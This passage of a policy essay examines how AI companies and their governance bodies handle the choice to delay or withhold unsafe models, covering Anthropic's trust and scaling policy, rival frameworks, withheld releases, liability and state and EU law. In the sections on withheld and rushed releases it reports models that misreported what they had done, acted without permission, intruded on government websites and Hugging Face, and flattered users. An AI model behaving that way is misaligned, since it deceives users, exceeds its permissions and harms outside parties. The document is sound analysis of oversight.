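The sample is also very small, since Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and disasters at two of them. At Ben & Jerry's, the disaster came after some twenty years in which the arrangement apparently worked well enough that nobody outside heard about it. Any disputes the guardians quietly won in those years would not appear in the record. The case is better evidence about how guardians should use their power than about whether they should have it. The directors publicly announced a decision that their owner was bound to fight and that they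 could not enforce, whereas a committee that delayed a launch by six weeks would be asking for much less.

### The "kill switch" before and after the listing

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because investors could undo it. A supermajority of shareholders could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had elected, a failsafe Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They argue that trustees who know this will be less inclined to provoke a crisis, and that investors can get rid of them if they do. Fortune (2026) noted that, on this argument, Anthropic's is the better model even though it has not solved the conflict between mission and profit.

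The listing came after their paper and changed who can overrule the trust. Outside investors now have at most 49.9% of the general vote, and large shareholders such as Amazon (14.6% of the stock) and Google (13.4%) have no general vote. If Mowshowitz is right that overruling the trust requires the support of the founders and employees, investors can no longer dismiss the trustees unless the founders agree.

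The deterrence part of the argument still holds, because trustees still have to worry that somebody will remove their powers if they overreach. A repeat of the Ben & Jerry's episode therefore remains unlikely. But the founders have themselves become something close to guardians. Through a single share with no claim on profits, they can outvote every other shareholder on general matters, and they have told investors that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". No investor can dismiss them. Their power ends only once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left in their joint company for 90 days.

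Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, they own a great deal of stock. By Fried and Reiter's reasoning, this should make them less likely to ruin investors for the sake of the mission, but more likely to do too little for it.

### Critics who want a trust that nobody can undo

People who want the trust to restrain the company have always seen the shareholders' power to remove it as a flaw. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. It concluded that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything "that stockholders don't like". Shareholders have the strongest reason to remove the trust when holding back is expensive, which is also when the trust matters most.

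This objection is hard to answer if the trustees use their appointments to keep the $2 billion model off the market for good, because anyone able to overrule them would have the motive and the time to do so. The objection is weaker if the trustees only delay the release briefly. Organizing a supermajority at a large company takes weeks, and the safety team might have its answer by then.

Shifting control from investors to founders helps only if the founders are more committed to safety than the investors. Tangermann reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the trust and the founders together hold the power, so outsiders can only choose whether to rely on their judgment. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

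Publishing the trust's full terms would make it less of a gamble. Outsiders could then check which shareholders can vote to abolish the trust, what majority they need, and whether trustees must be told about a dangerous model before its release. Anthropic could also let the trust delay a release for a fixed period while the directors consider the evidence, a power like that of OpenAI's committee. Fried and Reiter would have little reason to object, since a delay that ends automatically can't do investors much lasting damage.

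The trustees will matter more as the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share lapses. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which will slow any outsider trying to replace it. Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees are the right people to run the company, because the trust looks to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, an economist and a physicist. They would probably have to ask Anthropic's staff whether the virus result was a fluke, whereas two researchers on OpenAI's committee could judge that for themselves.

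## Whether companies have held back when it cost them

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

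This is the closest that so many AI companies have come to accepting a duty to hold back. The promise covers both training and release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company chooses its own thresholds and the commitments carry no penalties, so the strength of the promise depends on the companies' own frameworks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy paired dangerous abilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

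Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The clause in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

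The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. That same month, before activating them, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal it. That is plausible, but outsiders had only the company's word that it would have reached the same view without a deadline.

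Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that three things had gone wrong:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
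- Some of the safeguards it expected to need later were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND had judged its highest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible" to meet.

All three rested on the argument for shared restraint, that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will set the pace. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up its most expensive promise before it ever had to keep it.

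The timing gave critics another argument, because a company about to reach a threshold has an obvious reason to raise it. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did still address the risk by publishing a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6.

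### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures, such as protecting models against theft by well-resourced attackers, moved to the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic must now publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though the goals are not binding. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its most dangerous internal models and the models it sells, and explains why the benefits justify the risks.

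Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. The newest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if AI normally improves as much in a year as it would from nine times the computing power, a year at the doubled pace would bring as much improvement as 81 times the computing power (9 × 9).

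An appendix sets out when Anthropic will take account of its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
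| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises now have some practical importance. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the weeks before 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Yet none of the promises covers the imagined board, which faces a close rival with weak safeguards. A clear lead is also unlikely, since Dario Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

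In the appendix, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It had already clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, a freedom every company has without a policy.

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision about development and release. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if a major reason for going ahead is that rivals' models already make the world dangerous, so Anthropic's would add little danger. This is the trustees' nearest thing to a veto, because Anthropic's share-sale filing gives them no authority over releases. It covers the excuse that the imagined managers would be most tempted to use on Monday. However, the trustees would be approving a periodic report, not a launch,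 and the board need only consult them before changing the policy.

### The charge of a broken promise

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic over the change. The company had let others believe that its promise to pause was binding and, in their view, had failed to correct that impression.

The escape clause is only a partial defense of Anthropic, even though it made the promise conditional from the start. The clause was very narrow in 2023, when the policy won Anthropic much of its reputation, and the broader version sat in a footnote. Someone who joined in the policy's first year because Anthropic had promised to stop had good reason to take the promise at face value.

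A better defence is that keeping the promise in its written policy would have been worse. Williams and Freund describe three choices. Anthropic could have paused when the promise required it and fallen behind. It could have left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its models. The third choice, which it took, was to admit that it did not intend to stop alone. The old policy also discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

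Williams and Freund's first reaction to the honest version of Anthropic's framework was "rather negative", but they came to prefer it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have alarmed legislators more than a published report ever will. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so others might weaken theirs without publishing the new reports.

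Their case for honesty holds only if the old promise was unlikely to survive a real test, and they say they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If informed outsiders doubted the promise that much, removing it changed less than the headlines suggested, and similar promises from other companies deserve the same doubt. Anthropic's new position is also hard to reconcile with its unconditional promise in Seoul not to build what it could not make safe. The company can be consistent only if it sets its threshold for intolerable risk very high, or counts a risk as tolerable when rivals would create it anyway.

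### What the other companies promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks of their own, and each leaves room to respond to competitors.

| Company and version | When it would hold back | How rivals affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keeps its present safeguards against biological misuse in every case; promises delays only in the situations in its appendix | Stronger measures mostly depend on what rivals do |
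| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will not release a model with "high" dangerous abilities without sufficient safeguards; halts development at "critical" until it has specified safeguards for that level | May relax its requirements, after saying so publicly, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Will not generally release a model at a listed danger level until a company body approves the argument that it is safe | Its use of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
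| Meta, February 2025 | Will not release a model at "high" risk; stops development at "critical" | Counts a risk as critical only if the model would uniquely make an attack possible |

Meta's wording is the firmest about stopping, but the word "uniquely" limits when it applies. Once the imagined board's rival has launched a model that gives the same help with a virus, no later model would provide that help uniquely. OpenAI's framework would also let the board reconsider, but only if it confirmed that the danger had changed and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

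Anthropic's policy is stricter than the others on this danger, despite the dropped promise. The company must keep its classifiers and access controls on any model that could significantly help people with basic training to make such weapons, regardless of what other companies sell. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it found that it could not meet even these commitments.

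OpenAI's rule on critical abilities is one of the few that events have tested. According to Cailian, a Chinese financial news agency (2026), a model is critical in hacking if it could, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. When OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that Astra might be critical, it paused only the work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, rather than halting development. OpenAI could reply that it did not yet know whether Astra was critical, but a rule that applies only once a company is certain will usually apply too late.

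### Grading the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, tried to measure how much such documents commit a company to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion, and for each score they gave the supporting passages and suggested an improvement.

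Anthropic came first with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
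| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore triple the median score without inventing any new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where it could also adopt practices from older industries. Yet the median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. This is the most damaging result for the Seoul promise, because a company can hardly break a promise to stay below a level of risk it has never specified. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and that it is often unclear who has the final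 say.

The percentages come from a benchmark built from nuclear power and aviation, which may be too strict for a field that is only a few years old, as the researchers acknowledge. They also graded what companies had written rather than what they did, so a firm promise that a company later breaks scores better than a vague one that it keeps. Anthropic's 34%, for example, dates from before version 3.0 removed the promise to pause.

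### What companies have actually held back

Companies have nevertheless held back several systems, sometimes without any framework requiring it.

| What the company held back | How long | Who decided | Stated reason | Cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest version of GPT-2, a text generator | Nine months in 2019 | OpenAI | Misuse for fake news and spam | Small, as OpenAI had no products to sell | Two recent graduates published a copy in August |
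| Google's early chatbots | From about 2020 to March 2023 | Google's managers | Safety and fairness | Departing researchers and a lost lead | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| The first Claude | About six months, from 2022 | Anthropic | Safety research, and fear of starting a race | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Voicebox, which imitates voices | No release when announced in June 2023 | Meta | Misuse | Small, as it was a research project | Start-ups already sold voice cloning |
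| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organizations only, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Sales to everyone else | OpenAI offered a security model to vetted users |
| Training of OpenAI's newest models | Two weeks in August 2026, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack, and Astra's hacking ability | Later releases, and more computing for monitoring | Kept developing |
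| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September 2026 | OpenAI | Deception, and acting without permission | A launch planned for October | Anthropic later delayed its own next model |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Better security and alignment | Unknown | Google credited AI self-improvement for its latest gains |

GPT-2 set the pattern for staged releases. OpenAI published a small version in February 2019 and larger ones in May and August while it watched for misuse. It released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had accused it of seeking publicity, and graduates had built their own copy of the model, which showed how little one company could prevent. The delay did give other people some months to study the problem, and OpenAI lost almost nothing by waiting.

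The chatbots of 2022 are a harder test because a great deal of money turned out to be at stake. Google and Anthropic each had a working chatbot before ChatGPT appeared that November, and each had decided not to release it. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, both had products on the market. This is good evidence that unilateral restraint rarely survives competition, but it does not prove that either company acted wrongly by launching. Anthropic had held back partly for fear of starting a race, and that reason no longer applied by March 2023 because the race had already begun.

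Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company keeping a finished and valuable model from most customers. Anthropic gave it to a few dozen organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic made this decision on its own judgment, not because of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund had noted that version 3.0 of the policy dropped its references to cyber operations, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over its hacking ability less than two months later.

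A limited release stays limited only if the recipients can be trusted. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview on servers under its control, which makes this kind of leak much less likely.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was unusual because the model was nearly ready. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, though OpenAI planned to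 work on later and more capable models instead. Customers might well have complained about both faults, so product quality was also a reason not to release the model.

Beaumont also describes a second training pause, in the week before the cancellation. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, entered government websites without authorization. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Like the August pause, this one followed misbehaviour that had already reached other people's computers.

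### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic's latest delay came before the model existed. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The decision was not a response to an incident, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the next model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Constantin adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

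Amodei also announced in the same essay that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with this measure. Some launches have already been delayed. The company had moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior.

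Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research aimed at improving future ones. Staff can test the model during the wait. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer. It is a small step, since researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, but it restricts internal use, which almost none of the earlier cases in the table did.

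Some of these measures go further than anything Anthropic had promised. The company was delaying on its own nine months after it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its defenders can say that a company doesn't need a binding promise to act well. Critics can answer that Anthropic chose the delay's length, conditions and timing, and can end it whenever it wants.

### What six weeks might cost

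Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which comes to about $7.8 billion for six of the quarter's 13 weeks. The delay is likely to cost far less than that over six weeks, because customers will keep paying for the models Anthropic already sells. If the next model would have raised sales by 10%, the company would lose about $780 million over the six weeks next year when the model would have been on sale. The loss would keep growing if customers switched permanently to a rival.

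Lost time may matter more. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead and leave a company with no lead six weeks behind.

Safeguards can also cost more over time than a pause. OpenAI now monitors its models during much of their training and testing, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet (2026). Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring costs money for as long as a company trains models. This sort of restraint attracts little attention, and a company under financial pressure could quietly cut it.

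### Releases that went ahead

Other releases went ahead even though staff had objected or testing had been rushed. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried the company's Bard chatbot before launch had called it "a pathological liar" and asked Google not to release it. A senior manager had overruled her own team's risk evaluation, which had found that Bard was not ready. Google released Bard as an experiment in March, while trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

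The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the company released an update to the same model even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

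Google offered its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which include a promise of transparency. Google said it had kept its commitments.

None of these releases led to a known catastrophe, and Bard was probably more embarrassing than dangerous. The releases don't establish that any company knowingly released a model above its own limit for severe harm, but they suggest that safety work gets rushed when the launch date is fixed first. The imagined board also has a launch date. The models of 2026 are much more capable, so a rushed test would now be far more serious.

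### Why the public cases mislead

Published cases don't include every time a company held back. A researcher may drop a dangerous idea before it becomes a project, or a manager may delay a launch by a month without telling anyone. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for delays, which the public learned of only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit. Releases against advice also stay hidden unless an employee talks to a reporter. There is no reason to think that the two kinds of hidden cases are equally common.

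Companies also choose which cases to publicize. A delay makes a company look responsible, and warning that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its power. Outsiders can check few of the occasions when Amodei says Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead, and they can't tell how often it chose revenue instead.

A delay may have nothing to do with safety. In 2025 Meta put off releasing its largest Llama model, known as Behemoth, reportedly because staff doubted it was enough of an improvement. If Meta had blamed safety, few people could have contradicted it. Yicai quotes internet users who wondered, about OpenAI's August pause, whether safety might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic grew faster. A slowdown hurts a company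 more when it is behind, which makes the pause more impressive if the reason was genuine, but a company in that position also has more reason to want an excuse.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked the same thing about Anthropic, suggesting that the company had perhaps just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, above all by moving so many researchers to safety work. The reassignments are better evidence than the delay, because a company that only wanted good publicity would not need to reassign its senior staff. A third reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. The METR evaluators in Anthropic's offices might be able to settle the matter if they could see what the company had planned to train in November and what it used its computers for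 instead.

### Short delays, costly delays and refusals to build

Short delays are now fairly common. Since August 2026 two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each delayed training by weeks, and neither has visibly lost its place in the industry. Their delays are evidence against the claim that competition makes a six-week wait impossible.

There is much less evidence of companies holding back when it was expensive. Google and Anthropic probably lost the most by holding back their early chatbots, but neither knew at the time how large the market would be. Anthropic had a better idea of what it was giving up when it held back Mythos Preview, though it could still sell access to selected customers. It is hard to find a company that chose to delay knowing it would lose a large share of its revenue. The delay that Anthropic announced in November may become an example if it lasts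 well beyond January.

Companies may soon face a choice that they cannot settle by delaying a release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be made safe for the public. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

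One idea under discussion is to keep such models inside the companies permanently, which would satisfy a duty that covered only release. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

No frontier company has publicly refused to build a more capable system because it was too dangerous. OpenAI postponed its largest training run, and Anthropic moved its next one to January, but both planned to continue. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but it expected to replace the model with a better one. That makes the cancellation a poor precedent for the hypothetical board's $2 billion vote, because those directors would be giving up their model with nothing to sell in its place.

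## What liability and regulation add to a company's own restraint

The directors in the $2 billion vote would gain by releasing their model, and none of the companies' promises reliably prevents them from doing so. Outsiders can change that incentive through lawsuits after a release or laws passed before it.

### Negligence and strict liability

Anyone the model hurt would probably sue for negligence, which means proving that the company did not take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. Under his formula, a company must take any precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm.

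Suppose that launching the virus model on Monday carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. (All the numbers here are invented.) Waiting six weeks for the extra tests would cost the company $500 million. If the tests were certain to reveal the danger in time, the company would have to wait under Hand's formula. If they had only a 40% chance of revealing it, waiting would prevent $400 million of expected harm, less than it would cost, and the company could launch without being negligent.

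A company can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals are equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. The paper also argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because courts can use them to decide what a reasonable company would have done. A plaintiff might use a company's own safety framework in the same way.

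Causation would be harder to prove. A terrorist's crime would come between the company's conduct and the harm, and the company could argue that the terrorist would have got the same help from a rival's model. Nuclear operators have less room for this kind of defence because, according to Kierans and colleagues, they remain liable for harm that other people cause if their security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to bear similar responsibility for misuse.

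Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, so a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and release of frontier AI this way. If the extra tests had only a 40% chance of working, the company could launch the model under a negligence rule and owe the victims nothing. Strict liability would require it to compensate them, so it would have to consider whether the model was worth releasing at all.

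American courts would have to extend the category, which has mostly covered physical hazards. European countries are closer to strict liability for software. From 9 December 2026 they must apply new rules that treat software as a product and require its developer to pay for injuries caused by defects, without proof of carelessness. A victim must still show that the model was defective. The European Union abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

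### Harm too large to pay for

Liability deters a company less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the imagined company could pay at most $200 billion, its expected liability for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm would be $200 million, less than the $500 million it would lose by waiting. A company that considered only its own money would launch, even though waiting would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, twice what the delay would cost.

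The company's expected cost would still be $200 million if the disaster were ten times as large. Liability therefore deters moderate harm better than it deters the largest disasters, which most worry people who want companies to have a duty not to build or release unsafe systems.

A legislature could require the company to buy insurance. With $400 billion of cover, the victims could collect up to $600 billion. A fair premium for this risk would be $400 million, and if the insurer charged less after a successful six-week test, the company would have a reason to wait. Insurers would also want to inspect the company's safety work before setting a price. But $400 billion is several times what insurers have paid for any single disaster, and they have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from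 ordinary business policies.

Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses, incidents that did little harm but could easily have been much worse. Suppose a launch has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a near miss. The company's own expected loss falls $800 million short of the expected harm, so a court would have to award $80 billion after each near miss to make up the difference (1% of $80 billion is $800 million). The company could pay that, but it could never pay for the epidemic.

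| Rule (all numbers invented) | Company's expected cost of launching | Is waiting, at $500 million, cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| It could pay for all the harm | $1 billion | Yes |
| It can pay at most $200 billion | $200 million | No |
| The same, with $400 billion of compulsory insurance | $600 million | Yes |
| The same, with $80 billion of damages after a near miss but no insurance | $1 billion | Yes |
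| A legal cap on liability of $16 billion | $16 million | No |

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which did limited damage, is the sort of case Weil has in mind. But under current law a court could hardly award billions for it, because the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual harm. An $80 billion award for a near miss that caused $50 million of damage would be 1,600 times the damage. Weil's proposal also depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance, the award would have to be $800 billion, which the company could not pay either.

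### What nuclear power and aviation add

The United States dealt with the same problem in nuclear power by capping what operators owe. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set the cap at the most insurance the industry could get, which secures quick payment for victims but does nothing to reduce the danger. The cap is now about $16 billion. Each reactor's owner buys insurance, and after a serious accident all the owners contribute to a common pool.

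The nuclear industry's shared liability pool is a more useful model for AI than its liability cap. Reactor owners lose money when a competitor has an accident, so they have a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A similar pool would give Anthropic and OpenAI each a financial interest in how carefully the other tests its models.

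Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies a liability cap if a federal body certifies their safety practices. In the example above, a $16 billion cap would cut the company's expected cost to $16 million, so the cap would be a bad bargain unless the certifier could refuse certification. The nuclear regulator can refuse, because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. But even a licence does not guarantee safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's system before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while operators complied with formal procedures.

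Aviation has stricter documentation rules than AI. Manufacturers must record how they wrote and checked flight software, so that regulators can audit it. Kierans and colleagues think these requirements have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. A regulator must also approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and can ground it later. American officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after its two crashes. But they had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, so the power to refuse approval does little to restrain a company if the regulator depends on that company's judgment.

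### Which AI laws forbid an unsafe release

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. Because the bill also limited internal use, the imagined company could not have complied by keeping the virus model for its own staff.

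OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and he thought it might give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it, send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 forbids the virus model's release only if the company's own framework does. A company can loosen that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

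New York's legislators also began with a prohibition. Under the RAISE Act as they passed it in June 2025, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The final text drops the ban and requires companies to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, groups both states' laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported.

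The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies may show that they comply by following a code of practice, which goes further than the Act by committing signatories to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

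| Law | Does it forbid an unsafe release? | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes, and most internal use | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Only if the company's own framework does | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first text | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced before it took effect |
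| New York RAISE Act, final text | Only if the company's own framework does | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | No general ban, but officials can order a withdrawal | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

California's maximum penalty is 0.05% of the $2 billion at stake in the imagined vote, so it would matter to the directors mainly because it could bring bad publicity or be used as evidence in a later lawsuit. Europe's maximum penalty, 3% of yearly revenue, is large enough to deter them. It would be about $2 billion for a company with yearly revenue of $67 billion, which is four times Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter.

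Under the European code, a company still sets its own level of acceptable risk. The Act also mostly concerns models that a company puts on the European market, so it would probably not cover a model that an American company kept for its own research.

### When Washington took a model off the market

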